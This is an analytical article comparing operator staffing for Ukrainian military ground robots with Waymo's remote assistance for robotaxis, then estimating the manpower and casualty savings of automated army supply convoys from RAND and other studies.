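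## Staffing in fleets that work every day: Ukraine's ground robots and civilian robotaxis

Ukrainian brigades and robotaxi companies have to staff their vehicles every day, including for night work, repairs and recovery, whereas army trials end after a few weeks. One Ukrainian unit needs two people to pilot each robot, while Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars.

### A thousand missions a day

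Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The October count was 31,398, about a thousand a day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most of these missions took supplies to the front or brought wounded soldiers back.

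The growth came mainly from more units using robots. The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026) gives the figures for November 2025 and the number of units in March:

| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

Missions rose almost fivefold over these six months, but missions per unit rose by only about 40 percent. Even in May, the average unit completed just two missions a day.

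The official counts leave out failures. The ministry takes them from a points system in which units submit proof of each completed mission and spend the points on equipment. This gives units a reason to record every success, so some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. A one-hour delivery also counts the same as a 12-hour evacuation.

It is also unclear which missions the total covers. *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), a report by the state news agency Ukrinform, describes all of October's missions as supply or evacuation. But an officer quoted by The Insider said these make up only 47 percent of robot missions, and the rest are mine-laying, other engineering work and combat. If both are right, the robots completed about twice as many missions as were officially counted.

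### The people behind one supply run

CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes a night supply run by the company near Kharkiv that built Mr. Hook. A driver took the robot towards the front in a van, with a shotgun to use against drones. A pilot then drove the robot remotely while a co-pilot navigated. Jamming often disrupts the company's satellite navigation, so its operators navigate by video from a small drone overhead, which needs its own pilot. The robot reached the front in less than an hour, and soldiers came out of a dugout to unload it.

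With a drone overhead, such a run takes four people, not counting those who load and unload the robot. The company's engineers also need about a week to adapt each new robot for the front.

In RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026), the commander of the 32nd Mechanized Brigade's robot unit says that piloting five robots takes ten people, an operator-to-vehicle ratio of 2:1. The ten seem to be one working pilot and one resting pilot for each robot, with the planner counted among them. The figure excludes the technicians who reprogram and prepare the robots.

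Evacuating a wounded soldier takes more people. When Kyiv Post visited the 3rd Assault Brigade in November 2025, a junior and a senior operator were operating one robot together. Another person watched more than 25 video feeds to help the commander decide where to send robots. A drone scouts the route before each evacuation, and armed drones or a second robot carrying jammers sometimes provide cover. Planning the rescue of one soldier typically involves at least half a dozen parts of the brigade, though some, such as the ambulance crew, would be needed even without a robot.

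Robots also arrive unfinished. One platoon commander told Business Insider that his unit had received 40 to 50 different models and that only one was ready to use, according to UNIAN (2026). In the 32nd Brigade, soldiers raise the chassis, weld on protection, install Starlink terminals and connect the controls to a laptop. They then test the robot by having it haul logs out of a forest. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions, according to Modern War Institute. These workshops also repair aerial drones, so their full headcount overstates the staffing for ground robots.

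Recovering stuck or broken-down robots is the most dangerous part of the work, because it puts crews back on the roads the robots were keeping them off. When one of the 32nd Brigade's first robots got stuck, Russian forces landed a drone beside it to ambush whoever came to fetch it. On another occasion, the commander and two soldiers went to repair two robots that had broken down on their way to a wounded man. They missed their ride back, came under rocket fire and walked 15 kilometres to safety.

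Several advocates of ground robots say the robots have not reduced the number of soldiers needed. "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," an officer in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025). An official of the Come Back Alive foundation, which supports the Ukrainian army, told the Transatlantic Dialogue Center that robots change which specialists a unit needs without reducing its need for people. These statements are fairly credible because advocates have an interest in claiming that robots save staff.

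### Long routes and short courses

Units seldom publish how long their operators' shifts are. The 32nd Brigade's supply routes take 4 to 18 hours, with several stops to load and unload, and its pilots relieve each other so that someone is always concentrating. One evacuation took 12 hours. If each pilot drove for at most six hours a day, the limit a civilian remote driver suggested, an 18-hour route would need three pilots. The brigade has two pilots per robot, which would not be enough unless the robot spent much of that time at its stops.

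The robots spend most of their time standing still. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute (2026) said that his unit's Termit, a small tracked carrier, made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or about five hours per sortie and 12 percent of the month. Charging is one reason. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, an operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade says that his crew can wait six to eight hours for a robot to charge after a one-way trip through mud or snow.

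A crew could therefore look after several robots and drive them one at a time, which is why the 33rd Brigade's operator wants more of them. With more robots, the same pilots would be able to deliver more, until they had no time left to rest. So a unit may have more robots than operators even if each operator can drive only one at a time.

Training times vary as much as routes. The 3rd Assault Brigade's company of armed robots runs a six-week course, its commander says in Liuksikov (2025), *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*. The 33rd Brigade's operator, a 54-year-old who had been in the army for six months, learned of his new job the day before he was sent to the front. He trained there for several days, though full training usually takes several months. His commander rates the operators' preparation as high, but he might be reluctant to criticize it to a reporter.

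Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) reports that, with ground robot use expanding so quickly, experienced instructors are scarce and the best techniques become outdated in about six months. A robot maker said that ground robot operators have no simulators like those used to train drone pilots. One commander had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, which makes it easy for Russian drone crews to wait for them. Even a skilled driver can lose a robot this way, so operators need to learn planning as well as driving.

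The official number of operators may also be too low. At the 3rd Assault Brigade's school, people train before their units have a post for a robot operator, according to razomua.media's *Ground Drone Operator at GUR*, so a count of official posts would miss them.

Robots let an army use people who can no longer fight as infantry. The 32nd Brigade's unit includes wounded veterans and a machine gunner with gout, and a former ambulance driver taught himself to set up the robots' software. Moving such people into robot crews can help an army short of infantry even if the total number of soldiers stays the same.

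### Why another robot takes another operator

Bidochko wrote in September 2026 that each additional drone still generally needs another operator. Most ground robots have a neglect time, the period they can run without an operator's attention, close to zero. The 33rd Brigade's robot moves at about walking pace, and its operator sees only the front camera's view. At 5 km/h it travels 14 metres in ten seconds, far enough to drive into a crater or get wire caught in its tracks.

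An operator may not see the ground well enough even with several cameras. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan, recalls in his article for the Modern War Institute that he once spent nearly 40 minutes moving the robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he had to stop every few metres to compare the pictures, and he could not have driven a second robot at the same time.

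Aerial drones have fewer obstacles to avoid than ground robots. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) explains that small attack drones can fly themselves to set points, circle, and reconnect after briefly losing signal. Ground robots need constant attention because they cannot yet navigate reliably by themselves. Their operators also have to keep talking to the crews of the drones overhead.

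Attack drone pilots also generally fly one drone at a time, but they are soon free to fly another. The commander near Kharkiv told CEPA that attack drones can reach their targets in minutes, while ground robots take far more of an operator's time. However, ground robots can carry much heavier loads.

Automation had changed this only a little by late 2026. According to Bidochko, most systems sold as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and operators still make the important decisions. An official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told the Transatlantic Dialogue Center that Ukraine was aiming for "Level 4" automation, in which a person always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. Under SAE's definitions, a level 4 vehicle needs no such approval when driving in the conditions it was designed for. A military robot and a robotaxi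 that are both described as level 4 could therefore need very different numbers of staff.

The October 2026 mission in which a robot drove 93 percent of a supply route by itself shows how much operator time software could save. If the robot kept a steady speed, it needed a driver for 7 percent of the travel time, and the basic fan-out formula gives 14 such robots per operator. That is an upper limit, because the formula ignores the time robots spend waiting for an operator and the time staff spent scanning the route beforehand.

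Some operators do not want robots that drive themselves. In dev.ua's *50% of our unit’s fighters are former SZChshnyky*, the commander of the 3rd Assault Brigade's armed robots described his unit as "partly autonomy haters". He was happy for software to help with aiming and watching an area, but thought self-driving was unnecessary for armed robots on a battlefield. Supply units have more to gain from self-driving because they repeat similar trips many times.

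### One operator for several gun positions

One person can watch several robots if they stay still. Armed robots can wait in defensive positions for days while software searches for movement and heat, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026). The software tracks what it finds and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. This lets one operator cover three or four sectors from a shelter. The article does not name a unit that works this way every day, so the figure may describe what is possible more than what is normal.

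This is supervisory control, and it works because a stationary robot cannot get stuck or drive into a crater while nobody is watching. Operators may still be unable to attend to every robot if several sectors are attacked at once. The robots also sometimes need soldiers nearby to dig them in and, on many models, to clear jammed guns by hand.

The best-known example is a robot with a machine gun that, Kyiv Post reported, held a section of the front on its own for 45 days. But according to The Insider, operators sent it out every morning and brought it back every evening. If so, somebody had to drive it twice a day, and its crew could charge, reload and repair it overnight.

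Attacks with several moving robots are harder to staff. The 3rd Assault Brigade's commander told Liuksikov that it has used up to five robots at once, but he did not say how many operators were involved. In one attack described by Ukrainska Pravda, the brigade used two robots carrying explosives, one with a grenade launcher, and one for evacuation. One person would have difficulty driving them all remotely, because each had a different job at a different moment. None of the Ukrainian units described here reports having one person drive several robots at once.

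### Losses and failed missions

Robots' chances of survival vary widely between units. Bidochko cites the head of Tencore, which makes the Termit, as saying in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. He was repeating a customer's figure, and Tencore sells replacements. The Insider reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties.

The 32nd Brigade did much better, losing 38 robots in more than 500 successful missions, or about one for every 13. The 5th Assault Brigade lost some robots on their first sortie, while others completed dozens of missions, according to razomua.media (2026). The route, the season and the number of Russian drones overhead probably explain much of this variation, so an average for the whole front would be little use to a brigade planning its crews.

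An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. The share of robots lost may be different, since some of those that failed to arrive may have turned back or been towed home, and drones may destroy others on the way back from a successful delivery.

Units are also more likely to publicise their successes than their failures. One medical battalion reported six successful evacuations in which two robots covered 300 kilometres between them, according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Hit 9,000 Missions in March Alone*. Another evacuation became famous after a robot travelled 64 kilometres to bring back a soldier who had been wounded 33 days earlier. Six robots had already been lost trying to reach him, so only one attempt in seven succeeded, which an account of the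 final attempt alone would not show.

Failures also increase the staff time behind each delivery. Suppose every attempt takes two operators for five hours, about as long as the Termit's average sortie:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts per delivery | Operator-hours per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 20% | 5 | 50 |

Some failed attempts end early, which would lower the last two figures, but recovering a stuck robot could raise them again. Even with identical robots and crews, a unit on a bad route may therefore need more than four times as many operator-hours as a unit on a good one to make the same deliveries.

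Independent counts of losses are far too low. Researchers using published photos and videos had confirmed that 207 Ukrainian ground robots were lost by 1 April 2026. The brigade that Tencore's head described would have lost that many in about three and a half months, at two robots a day.

Ukraine's official figures for Russian losses are also inconsistent. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022, as Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The higher figure may include robots that were hit but not destroyed.

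### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each week the cars drove more than four million miles (6.4 million kilometres) and gave more than 400,000 rides. The 70 included an emergency team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, so fewer than 70 people were handling routine requests from the cars.

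Filling those 70 seats around the clock also requires relief shifts. If each assistant works 40 hours a week, that takes 294 people, or about one for every ten cars. That is still very few, but the count excludes the mechanics, cleaners and other staff who keep the cars on the road.

Waymo's remote assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. The company told a US senator that it had never used remote driving on public roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had happened only in training. The cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

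About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. In its letter, Waymo put the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. A remote driver would struggle with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way at city speeds, but it hardly matters to an assistant answering a query from a car that can drive itself.

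Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) questioned Waymo and six other companies, and none disclosed how often their cars request help. The rate also cannot be calculated from Waymo's published headcount. Its cars cover about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. Assuming each request takes half a minute, assistants would be answering one every three miles if they were always busy, or one every 28 miles if they were busy a tenth of the time.

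Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, disclosed more in November 2023, shortly after it suspended its driverless service because of a serious accident. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company told CNBC that a car asked for help every four to five miles (six to eight kilometres) and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, the assistants would have been busy between 30 and 80 percent of the time.

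The New York Times reported at the time that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car. That count included many workers besides remote assistants, so it is consistent with the company's much lower figure. A company that wants its cars to look independent has an incentive to publish only the smaller number. Waymo had a similar incentive in 2026, when it wrote to a senator who had criticised the industry's reliance on remote staff.

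### Why the two fleets are so far apart

The 32nd Brigade's ten pilots include people who are resting, while Waymo's 70 assistants are all on duty. A fair comparison has to treat relief staff the same way:

| | 32nd Brigade's robots | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Operators at work, per vehicle | About 1:1 | 1:43 |
| Operators including relief, per vehicle | 2:1 | About 1:10, with a 40-hour week |
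| Operators' task | Driving the whole route | Answering questions |
| Staff left out | Technicians, drone pilots, van drivers | Mechanics, cleaners, other depot staff |

With relief operators included, the Ukrainian unit needs about 20 times as many operators per vehicle as Waymo. The ratio would probably be smaller if both counted all their staff, but neither has published enough to calculate it.

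The most important reason is that Waymo's cars drive themselves. They use roads that have lane markings and traffic laws, and the company maps these roads in advance. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that finding a way across a battlefield is at least as complex as driving on such roads and needs a huge amount of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot much more expensive, while putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on its radio link. Shelling can also make a map outdated overnight, so a robot following it may drive into a new crater.

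City mobile networks are also much steadier than links near the front. According to Modern War Institute, Starlink terminals in Ukraine sometimes carry as little as 10 megabits per second, which results in poor video. A robotaxi can keep driving on a poor connection unless it needs help from a remote operator, but a remotely driven robot needs usable video all the time, so its operator has to monitor the connection as well as the road.

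A robotaxi in trouble can usually stop and wait for an assistant with little risk to the car, though it may cause a traffic jam, as in San Francisco's power cut. Waymo can therefore let its cars queue for a small pool of assistants. A robot in the kill zone may be destroyed while it waits, so each one needs an operator who is ready to act at once.

Enemy fire also raises the cost per sortie of the computer and sensors that let a robot drive itself. Suppose they cost $10,000, about as much as the commander near Kharkiv said a whole robot costs. If the robot survives two sorties, as near Pokrovsk, they add $5,000 to the cost of each. If it survives 18, they add about $560 to each. A Waymo car gives more than 130 rides a week, so even a far more expensive computer adds little to the cost of each ride. On the most dangerous routes, a brigade may do better to buy a second simple robot and train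 another operator.

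## Counting the soldiers and casualties that automation saves

No army routinely runs convoys of heavy automated trucks, so estimates of how many soldiers and lives they could save come from models. The best known is RAND's 2020 study of US Army convoys, which estimates how many fewer soldiers would be at risk on the road. This is easier to estimate than how many would escape death or injury.

### RAND's three convoys

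RAND compared three arrangements with current practice:

| Arrangement | Who rides in the trucks | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the lead truck, one soldier in each follower | 28% |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck, nobody in the followers | 37% |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody | 78% |

*Automating Army Convoys*, a RAND study led by Shawn McKay, reports that each heavy cargo truck normally carries two soldiers. The minimally manned convoy therefore removes one soldier from each follower. Removing the second should double the saving from 28 to 56 percent, but RAND's figure for empty followers is 37 percent. Either some of those trucks keep their crews, or extra people join the convoy.

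The need to recover stopped trucks is a likely reason. In *Autonomous Convoys*, a Canadian officer's paper that draws on RAND's full report, Perry (2021) explains that when an empty follower truck can't continue, a driver has to get out of an accompanying armoured vehicle and take over the truck. The convoy has to bring such drivers along, and they are at risk too. Even in the fully autonomous convoy, 22 percent of the soldiers remain at risk, probably as escorts or as supervisors close to the trucks.

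Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* adds that, according to RAND, followers with one soldier each would raise soldiers' productivity by 38 percent. This looks like the same saving expressed another way. If 72 soldiers move the cargo that used to take 100, each moves about 39 percent more, and rounding can explain the one-point difference.

In 2020, RAND judged follower vehicles with one soldier aboard ready for towns and highways. According to a summary of the study by McKay, the technology for followers with no one aboard might be ready for highways in 2019 at the earliest. In late 2026, the Army was still waiting for prototypes of its new system.

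### Ten trucks and four escorts

A hypothetical convoy shows how much the saving depends on the escort. Its ten cargo trucks carry two soldiers each, and its four escort vehicles carry three each, as in the standard team Henry describes, for a total of 32 people.

| Arrangement | In the trucks | In the escort | Total | Reduction | RAND's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convoy | 20 | 12 | 32 | | |
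| One soldier in each follower | 11 | 12 | 23 | 28% | 28% |
| Empty followers | 2 | 12 | 14 | 56% | 37% |
| No truck crews | 0 | 12 | 12 | 63% | 78% |

The match for one-soldier followers may be a coincidence, because the other results differ widely from RAND's. A 37 percent reduction would leave about 20 people in this convoy instead of 14. Two more armoured vehicles with three people each would account for the difference, as would keeping crews in four of the ten trucks instead of one. A 78 percent reduction would leave seven people, so the escort would have to shrink as well. Henry suggests that uncrewed escort vehicles could one day follow crewed ones.

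Automation saves a smaller share of the people in a short convoy than in a long one. Juling (2023), in *Truck Platooning*, describes a typical NATO unit of three to six cargo trucks with four security vehicles and a scout vehicle ahead. If each truck carries two people and each of the other vehicles carries three, a six-truck convoy has 27 people, and removing the crews from all but the lead truck saves 37 percent of them. In a three-truck convoy, it saves 19 percent.

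More optimistic estimates leave out the escort. The U.S. Army's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes a hypothetical 20-vehicle convoy that would need two soldiers instead of 40, a reduction of 95 percent. Coun­ting one standard escort team of 12, it would need 14 soldiers instead of 52, a reduction of 73 percent. The lead vehicle would also have 19 vehicles following it, about twice as many as the Army planned for the 2030s.

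Soldiers freed by automation may still travel on the road. C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018) calculated that automating seven trucks would free 14 to 21 soldiers, who could then escort convoys in better-armoured vehicles. They would be safer there, but a simple count of soldiers at risk would not change.

Moving them could still be worthwhile. In *Leader-Follower (LF) Technology for Convoy Operations*, a presentation by an Army contractor, Bell explains that cargo trucks already carry as much armour as they can without losing payload and mobility. Truck units had also lost a lot of hauling capacity because they had to supply the escort crews themselves. In the ten-truck example, the 32 people needed for one convoy could run two with uncrewed followers, with four to spare. The unit would move twice the cargo, if it had the trucks, but 28 people would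 still be on the road.

### What drivers do besides driving

Drivers also load and guard their trucks. Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler (2019), in *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team*, a thesis by three American supply officers, warns that a convoy with two soldiers instead of 20 would take much longer to prepare and unload. Several other jobs also need a new owner:

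| Job | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|
| Loading and unloading | Forklift operators at the depot, soldiers of the receiving unit |
| Daily checks and repairs | Mechanics, plus technicians for the automation kit |
| Guarding the truck | A larger escort |
| Taking over a stopped truck | Spare drivers in an armoured vehicle, or a remote driver |
| Refuelling, parking and reversing with a trailer | Staff at each stop, or a remote driver |
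| Commanding the convoy and navigating | Crews of the lead truck and escort vehicles |

Suppose two people need half an hour to load one truck. Twenty soldiers can load ten trucks in half an hour. Two soldiers would need five hours, and another five to unload at the other end. To keep the old pace, the army would need 18 extra loaders at each end, or 36 people to replace the 18 it took off the road.

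Loaders can serve several convoys a day, so a busy depot may still need fewer people overall. A front-line position that receives one delivery a night can't share loaders between convoys. Its own soldiers have to leave cover to unload, and with fewer helpers they stay outside longer.

The kits also create work. Bobzin and colleagues expect units to need more electronics repairers and a stock of special parts, while trucks that run longer each day need more servicing. They suggest retraining some of the freed drivers as mechanics or forklift operators, which would be useful but would reduce the manpower saving.

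The remaining jobs may also be harder to fill. According to McKay's summary, automated convoys would need fewer beginners and more senior drivers, because the crew of a lead truck has to manage the vehicles behind it as well as its own. Senior drivers start as beginners, so an army that recruits too few beginners may be short of convoy leaders several years later.

### What happened when the Air Force removed the pilot

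The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones show that an aircraft with nobody aboard can need a large staff. A pilot and a sensor operator control each one from the ground, often by satellite from the United States. A separate crew near the runway usually handled take-off and landing. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that, by the Air Force's count, it took at least 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 fighter mission took fewer than 100.

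The comparison makes the drone's staffing look too high because the drone was in the air much longer. If an F-16 mission needs 100 people and lasts four hours, it takes 25 people per hour of flight, compared with seven for the Predator. The Predator total also included mechanics and the analysts who studied its video, and a supply truck has little need for analysts.

A pilot in a cockpit has to land and rest, but a drone can keep flying while crews on the ground take over from one another. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Air Force considered about ten pilots the right number for each continuous drone patrol. Uncrewed trucks that run around the clock would likewise need relief operators and more mechanics, so an army could get more work from each person and still need more people in total. Ukraine's robot crews, with two pilots for each vehicle, have not reduced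 their units' need for soldiers.

### The promise of 50 percent more cargo

The Army's most specific promise is about output. In February 2025, a general predicted that ATV-S would raise throughput by 50 percent, Breaking Defense reported, but the Army had not yet fielded the trucks. FW MAG's *US Army awards prototype contracts for autonomous transport vehicles but future uncertain* repeats the figure and also says the trucks should need fewer people.

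Bobzin and colleagues used the same percentage about five years earlier, and their thesis shows one way to derive it. Safety rules generally give each driver eight hours of rest a day, so a truck whose two drivers travel together can run for 16 hours. A truck that doesn't need drivers can in theory run for 24 hours, or 1.5 times as long. The Army appears to expect a gain for the same reason. Automated Warehouse's *Neya Systems, Carnegie Robotics, and RRAI earn Army vehicle contracts* reports that the Army wanted more throughput from trucks that don't depend on operators' work and rest cycles.

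The thesis simulated 33 trucks supplying an infantry brigade for 21 days. Each of six battalions was supposed to keep at least two days' stock of every kind of supply. With ordinary trucks, stocks fell below that level 37 times. With automation, they fell below it four times, and never below 1.975 days.

Bobzin and colleagues assumed the 50 percent in their simulation, so the results can't confirm it. They represented automation by giving the brigade 50 percent more trucks. They also assumed that uncrewed trucks drove as well as crewed ones and broke down no more often, and they left out enemy attacks. Even so, they did not find a clear need for the technology, because battalions supplied by ordinary trucks never ran out of anything. Fuel was scarce in both cases because the brigade had only five fuel trucks, while some of the other automated trucks had nothing to carry. Replacing a few cargo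 trucks with fuel trucks might have helped as much as automation.

Breakdowns and loading could cancel much of the gain. In the simulation, 85 percent of trucks were in working order on an average day. The table shows how output would compare with that of ordinary trucks, at 85 percent and 16 hours a day, if automated trucks broke down more often or spent part of their extra eight hours standing at a depot.

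| Trucks in working order | 24 hours a day | 22 hours a day | 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +50% | +38% | +25% |
| 75% | +32% | +21% | +10% |
| 65% | +15% | +5% | −4% |

An army also has to choose how to use the gain. Bobzin and colleagues describe three options: move the same cargo with fewer people and trucks, move somewhat more with fewer people, or buy extra trucks and move much more with the same people. A unit can't get both the largest manpower saving and the largest increase in cargo. Johnson and colleagues expected the Army to choose protection and throughput over smaller truck companies.

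More driving also offsets part of the reduction in exposure. The ten-truck convoy with empty followers has 14 people on the road instead of 32. If it uses the time saved to drive 24 hours a day instead of 16, its daily total falls from 512 soldier-hours to 336, a reduction of 34 percent. The reduction would be 56 percent if it still drove 16 hours a day.

### Why casualties may not fall as far as exposure

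Empty cabs save lives if the enemy hits vehicles at random, but far fewer if the enemy can recognise the crewed vehicle. The table leaves out the escort and assumes that one attack destroys one of the ten trucks. It gives the average number of soldiers in that truck.

| How the enemy chooses | Ordinary trucks | One soldier in each follower | Empty followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
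| The leader half the time, otherwise at random | 2 | 1.55 | 1.1 |
| Always the leader | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, using uncrewed followers takes 18 of the 20 soldiers out of the trucks but saves nobody in that attack. The enemy would have good reason to target the lead truck, because the trucks behind may stop without it. Better armour for the lead truck would help, and Johnson and colleagues describe an armoured leader with a gunner as the Army's goal.

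A RAND wargame points to the same incentive. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* describes a tabletop battle between American and Russian companies with uncrewed combat vehicles. Knocking out the crewed control vehicles effectively disabled the uncrewed ones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose* (2021). The researchers wrote the game's rules, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in combat. The game also involved fighting vehicles rather than supply trucks.

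The soldiers who remain also have fewer comrades to help them. Bobzin and colleagues think that the two people left in a ten-truck convoy would each be in much greater danger during an ambush, and that commanders would struggle to justify the risk. A larger escort would protect them, but each extra vehicle puts three more people on the road and takes them away from another task.

The saving depends on travel time as well as the number of soldiers. An ordinary convoy of 32 people that drives for four hours spends 128 soldier-hours on the road. With empty follower trucks, 14 people would spend 56 soldier-hours, a reduction of 56 percent. If stalled trucks stretched the journey to six hours, the total would rise to 84 soldier-hours and the reduction would fall to 34 percent. At a little over nine hours, there would be no saving. Soldier-hours could also understate the danger of a long halt,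 because a stationary convoy is easier to find and hit than a moving one.

Soldiers may have to make another trip to fetch a truck left behind. If six soldiers in two vehicles take two hours, the trip adds 12 soldier-hours, perhaps at a place the enemy is already watching. If the unit abandons the truck instead, it loses the cargo, which the enemy may capture.

Automation may also make a convoy easier to find. Perry notes that followers using radar and laser scanners give off more detectable signals than ordinary trucks. Friendly jammers, which convoys may carry against roadside bombs, could disable these followers. Followers that track the leader by camera avoid most of this problem, but dust or smoke can hide the leader from them.

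Removing the crew from every truck does not necessarily move the operators to safety. At Fort Irwin, the crews of robotic combat vehicles had to stay within 500 to 2,000 metres of them. If a supply convoy relied on radios with a similar range, its operators would have to follow close behind, and an accurate count of exposed soldiers would include them.

### Old casualty rates and a new estimate

In 2007, about one person was killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 39 in Iraq, according to a 2009 study by the Army Environmental Policy Institute. At the Afghan rate, 1,000 convoys would mean about 42 casualties. If casualties fell in proportion to the number of soldiers at risk, as estimated by RAND, followers carrying one soldier would prevent about 12 of those casualties and empty followers about 15.

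Planners shouldn't apply these rates to a war like Ukraine's. The rates date from a period when roadside bombs and ambushes were the main threats, whereas drone pilots in Ukraine can pick out a vehicle and follow it. The rates are also per convoy, with no adjustment for a convoy's length or the number of people in it.

Henry cites a Pentagon official's statement that 52 percent of battlefield casualties happen while soldiers are delivering supplies. If that share were right and automation prevented 37 percent of those casualties, total casualties would fall by about 19 percent. Some casualties result from road accidents, which automation might also reduce. Bobzin and colleagues suggest that automation could in theory avoid the 90 percent of accidents that come from human error. But the software would have to make no serious errors, and the lead driver would have to make none that the following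 vehicles repeat.

Using less fuel would make some convoys unnecessary. Henry mentions possible fuel savings of up to 40 percent from automated driving. Tests that Juling cites found savings of about 4 to 7 percent when trucks drove close behind one another, in one case nine metres apart. Military convoys in open country keep 80 to 200 metres between trucks to limit the damage from an attack, so they would lose most of that benefit.

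In 2024, Ukraine's General Staff estimated that ground robots could reduce personnel losses by up to 30 percent. This is plausible only for units that lose many soldiers doing work robots can take over. If, for example, carrying supplies and wounded soldiers accounts for 40 percent of a brigade's losses, robots would have to prevent three-quarters of those losses to reach 30 percent. If robots took over half of the trips and every trip was equally dangerous, the brigade's losses would fall by 20 percent, minus the losses from recovering stuck robots.

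Comparing similar units on the same stretch of front, with and without robots, would be a fairer test of whether robots reduce casualties than comparing a brigade before and after it received them, because the number of enemy drones and the width of the kill zone have also changed. The test would also need to record what each casualty was doing at the time. Ukraine's mission counts measure how much work robots do, but not how many soldiers would have died doing it.

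### The case for keeping a cab

A driver-optional truck can be useful before its software is good enough to drive alone. With one soldier in each follower, the ten-truck convoy puts nine fewer people on the road and still has someone in every cab to restart a stalled truck, or to drive the rest of the way if jamming disables the automation. In Europe, where Juling found no common law on automated convoys, a driver aboard may also make it easier to use public roads.

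While one driver rides in the truck to supervise it, the other can get proper sleep at the base. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, exhausted crews often limit resupply in large American training exercises. Two drivers taking turns can keep a truck running day and night, but each would have to supervise for 12 hours a day, three times the limit per shift that Uber set for its safety drivers. A unit might therefore need a third driver or regular halts.

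Long drives on good roads suit this arrangement best. During the 2024 exercise in Saudi Arabia, soldiers took automated trucks across highways with drivers aboard who could switch between manual and automated driving. A sergeant told DVIDS that the aim was to show the system could work for long hours in harsh conditions.

The greatest potential benefit comes from taking drivers out of the trucks for the most dangerous part of a route. Suppose the ten trucks travel 100 kilometres and only the last 15 kilometres are within easy reach of enemy drones. The drivers and escorts stop at a shelter, and the trucks go on alone at 30 km/h. The dangerous stretch takes half an hour each way, so each of the 32 people avoids an hour in the open. Human drivers still cover the other 85 kilometres, where they are useful and fairly safe.

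A kit for an existing truck is also much cheaper than a new vehicle. Bobzin and colleagues put the earlier Army kit's price at about a quarter of the price of a new Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a light armoured truck. The army also still has an ordinary truck if the automation works poorly.

### The case against it

The dangerous stretch of a route is usually also the hardest to automate, because it is likely to have the worst roads, the most jamming and fresh craters that no map shows. If the trucks can't drive it alone, commanders must either put the drivers back in or send a crewed lead vehicle, probably with an escort. A lead vehicle and a full escort would put 14 people on that stretch. Soldiers are then still exposed where removing them mattered most, and the army has paid for both a driver and the automation.

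Even when the trucks can go on alone, people have to wait for them. Thirty-two soldiers and their escort vehicles at a regular handover point would make an attractive target. The unit could move the point each night, but it would need a hidden place with room for the convoy every time. If a truck failed in the last 15 kilometres, some of the waiting soldiers might have to go in after it.

A cab also makes it easy to postpone the change. As long as every truck has a seat, a commander can put a soldier in it whenever the software seems unreliable, and after a few failures this may become routine. The army would then save at most one crew position per truck.

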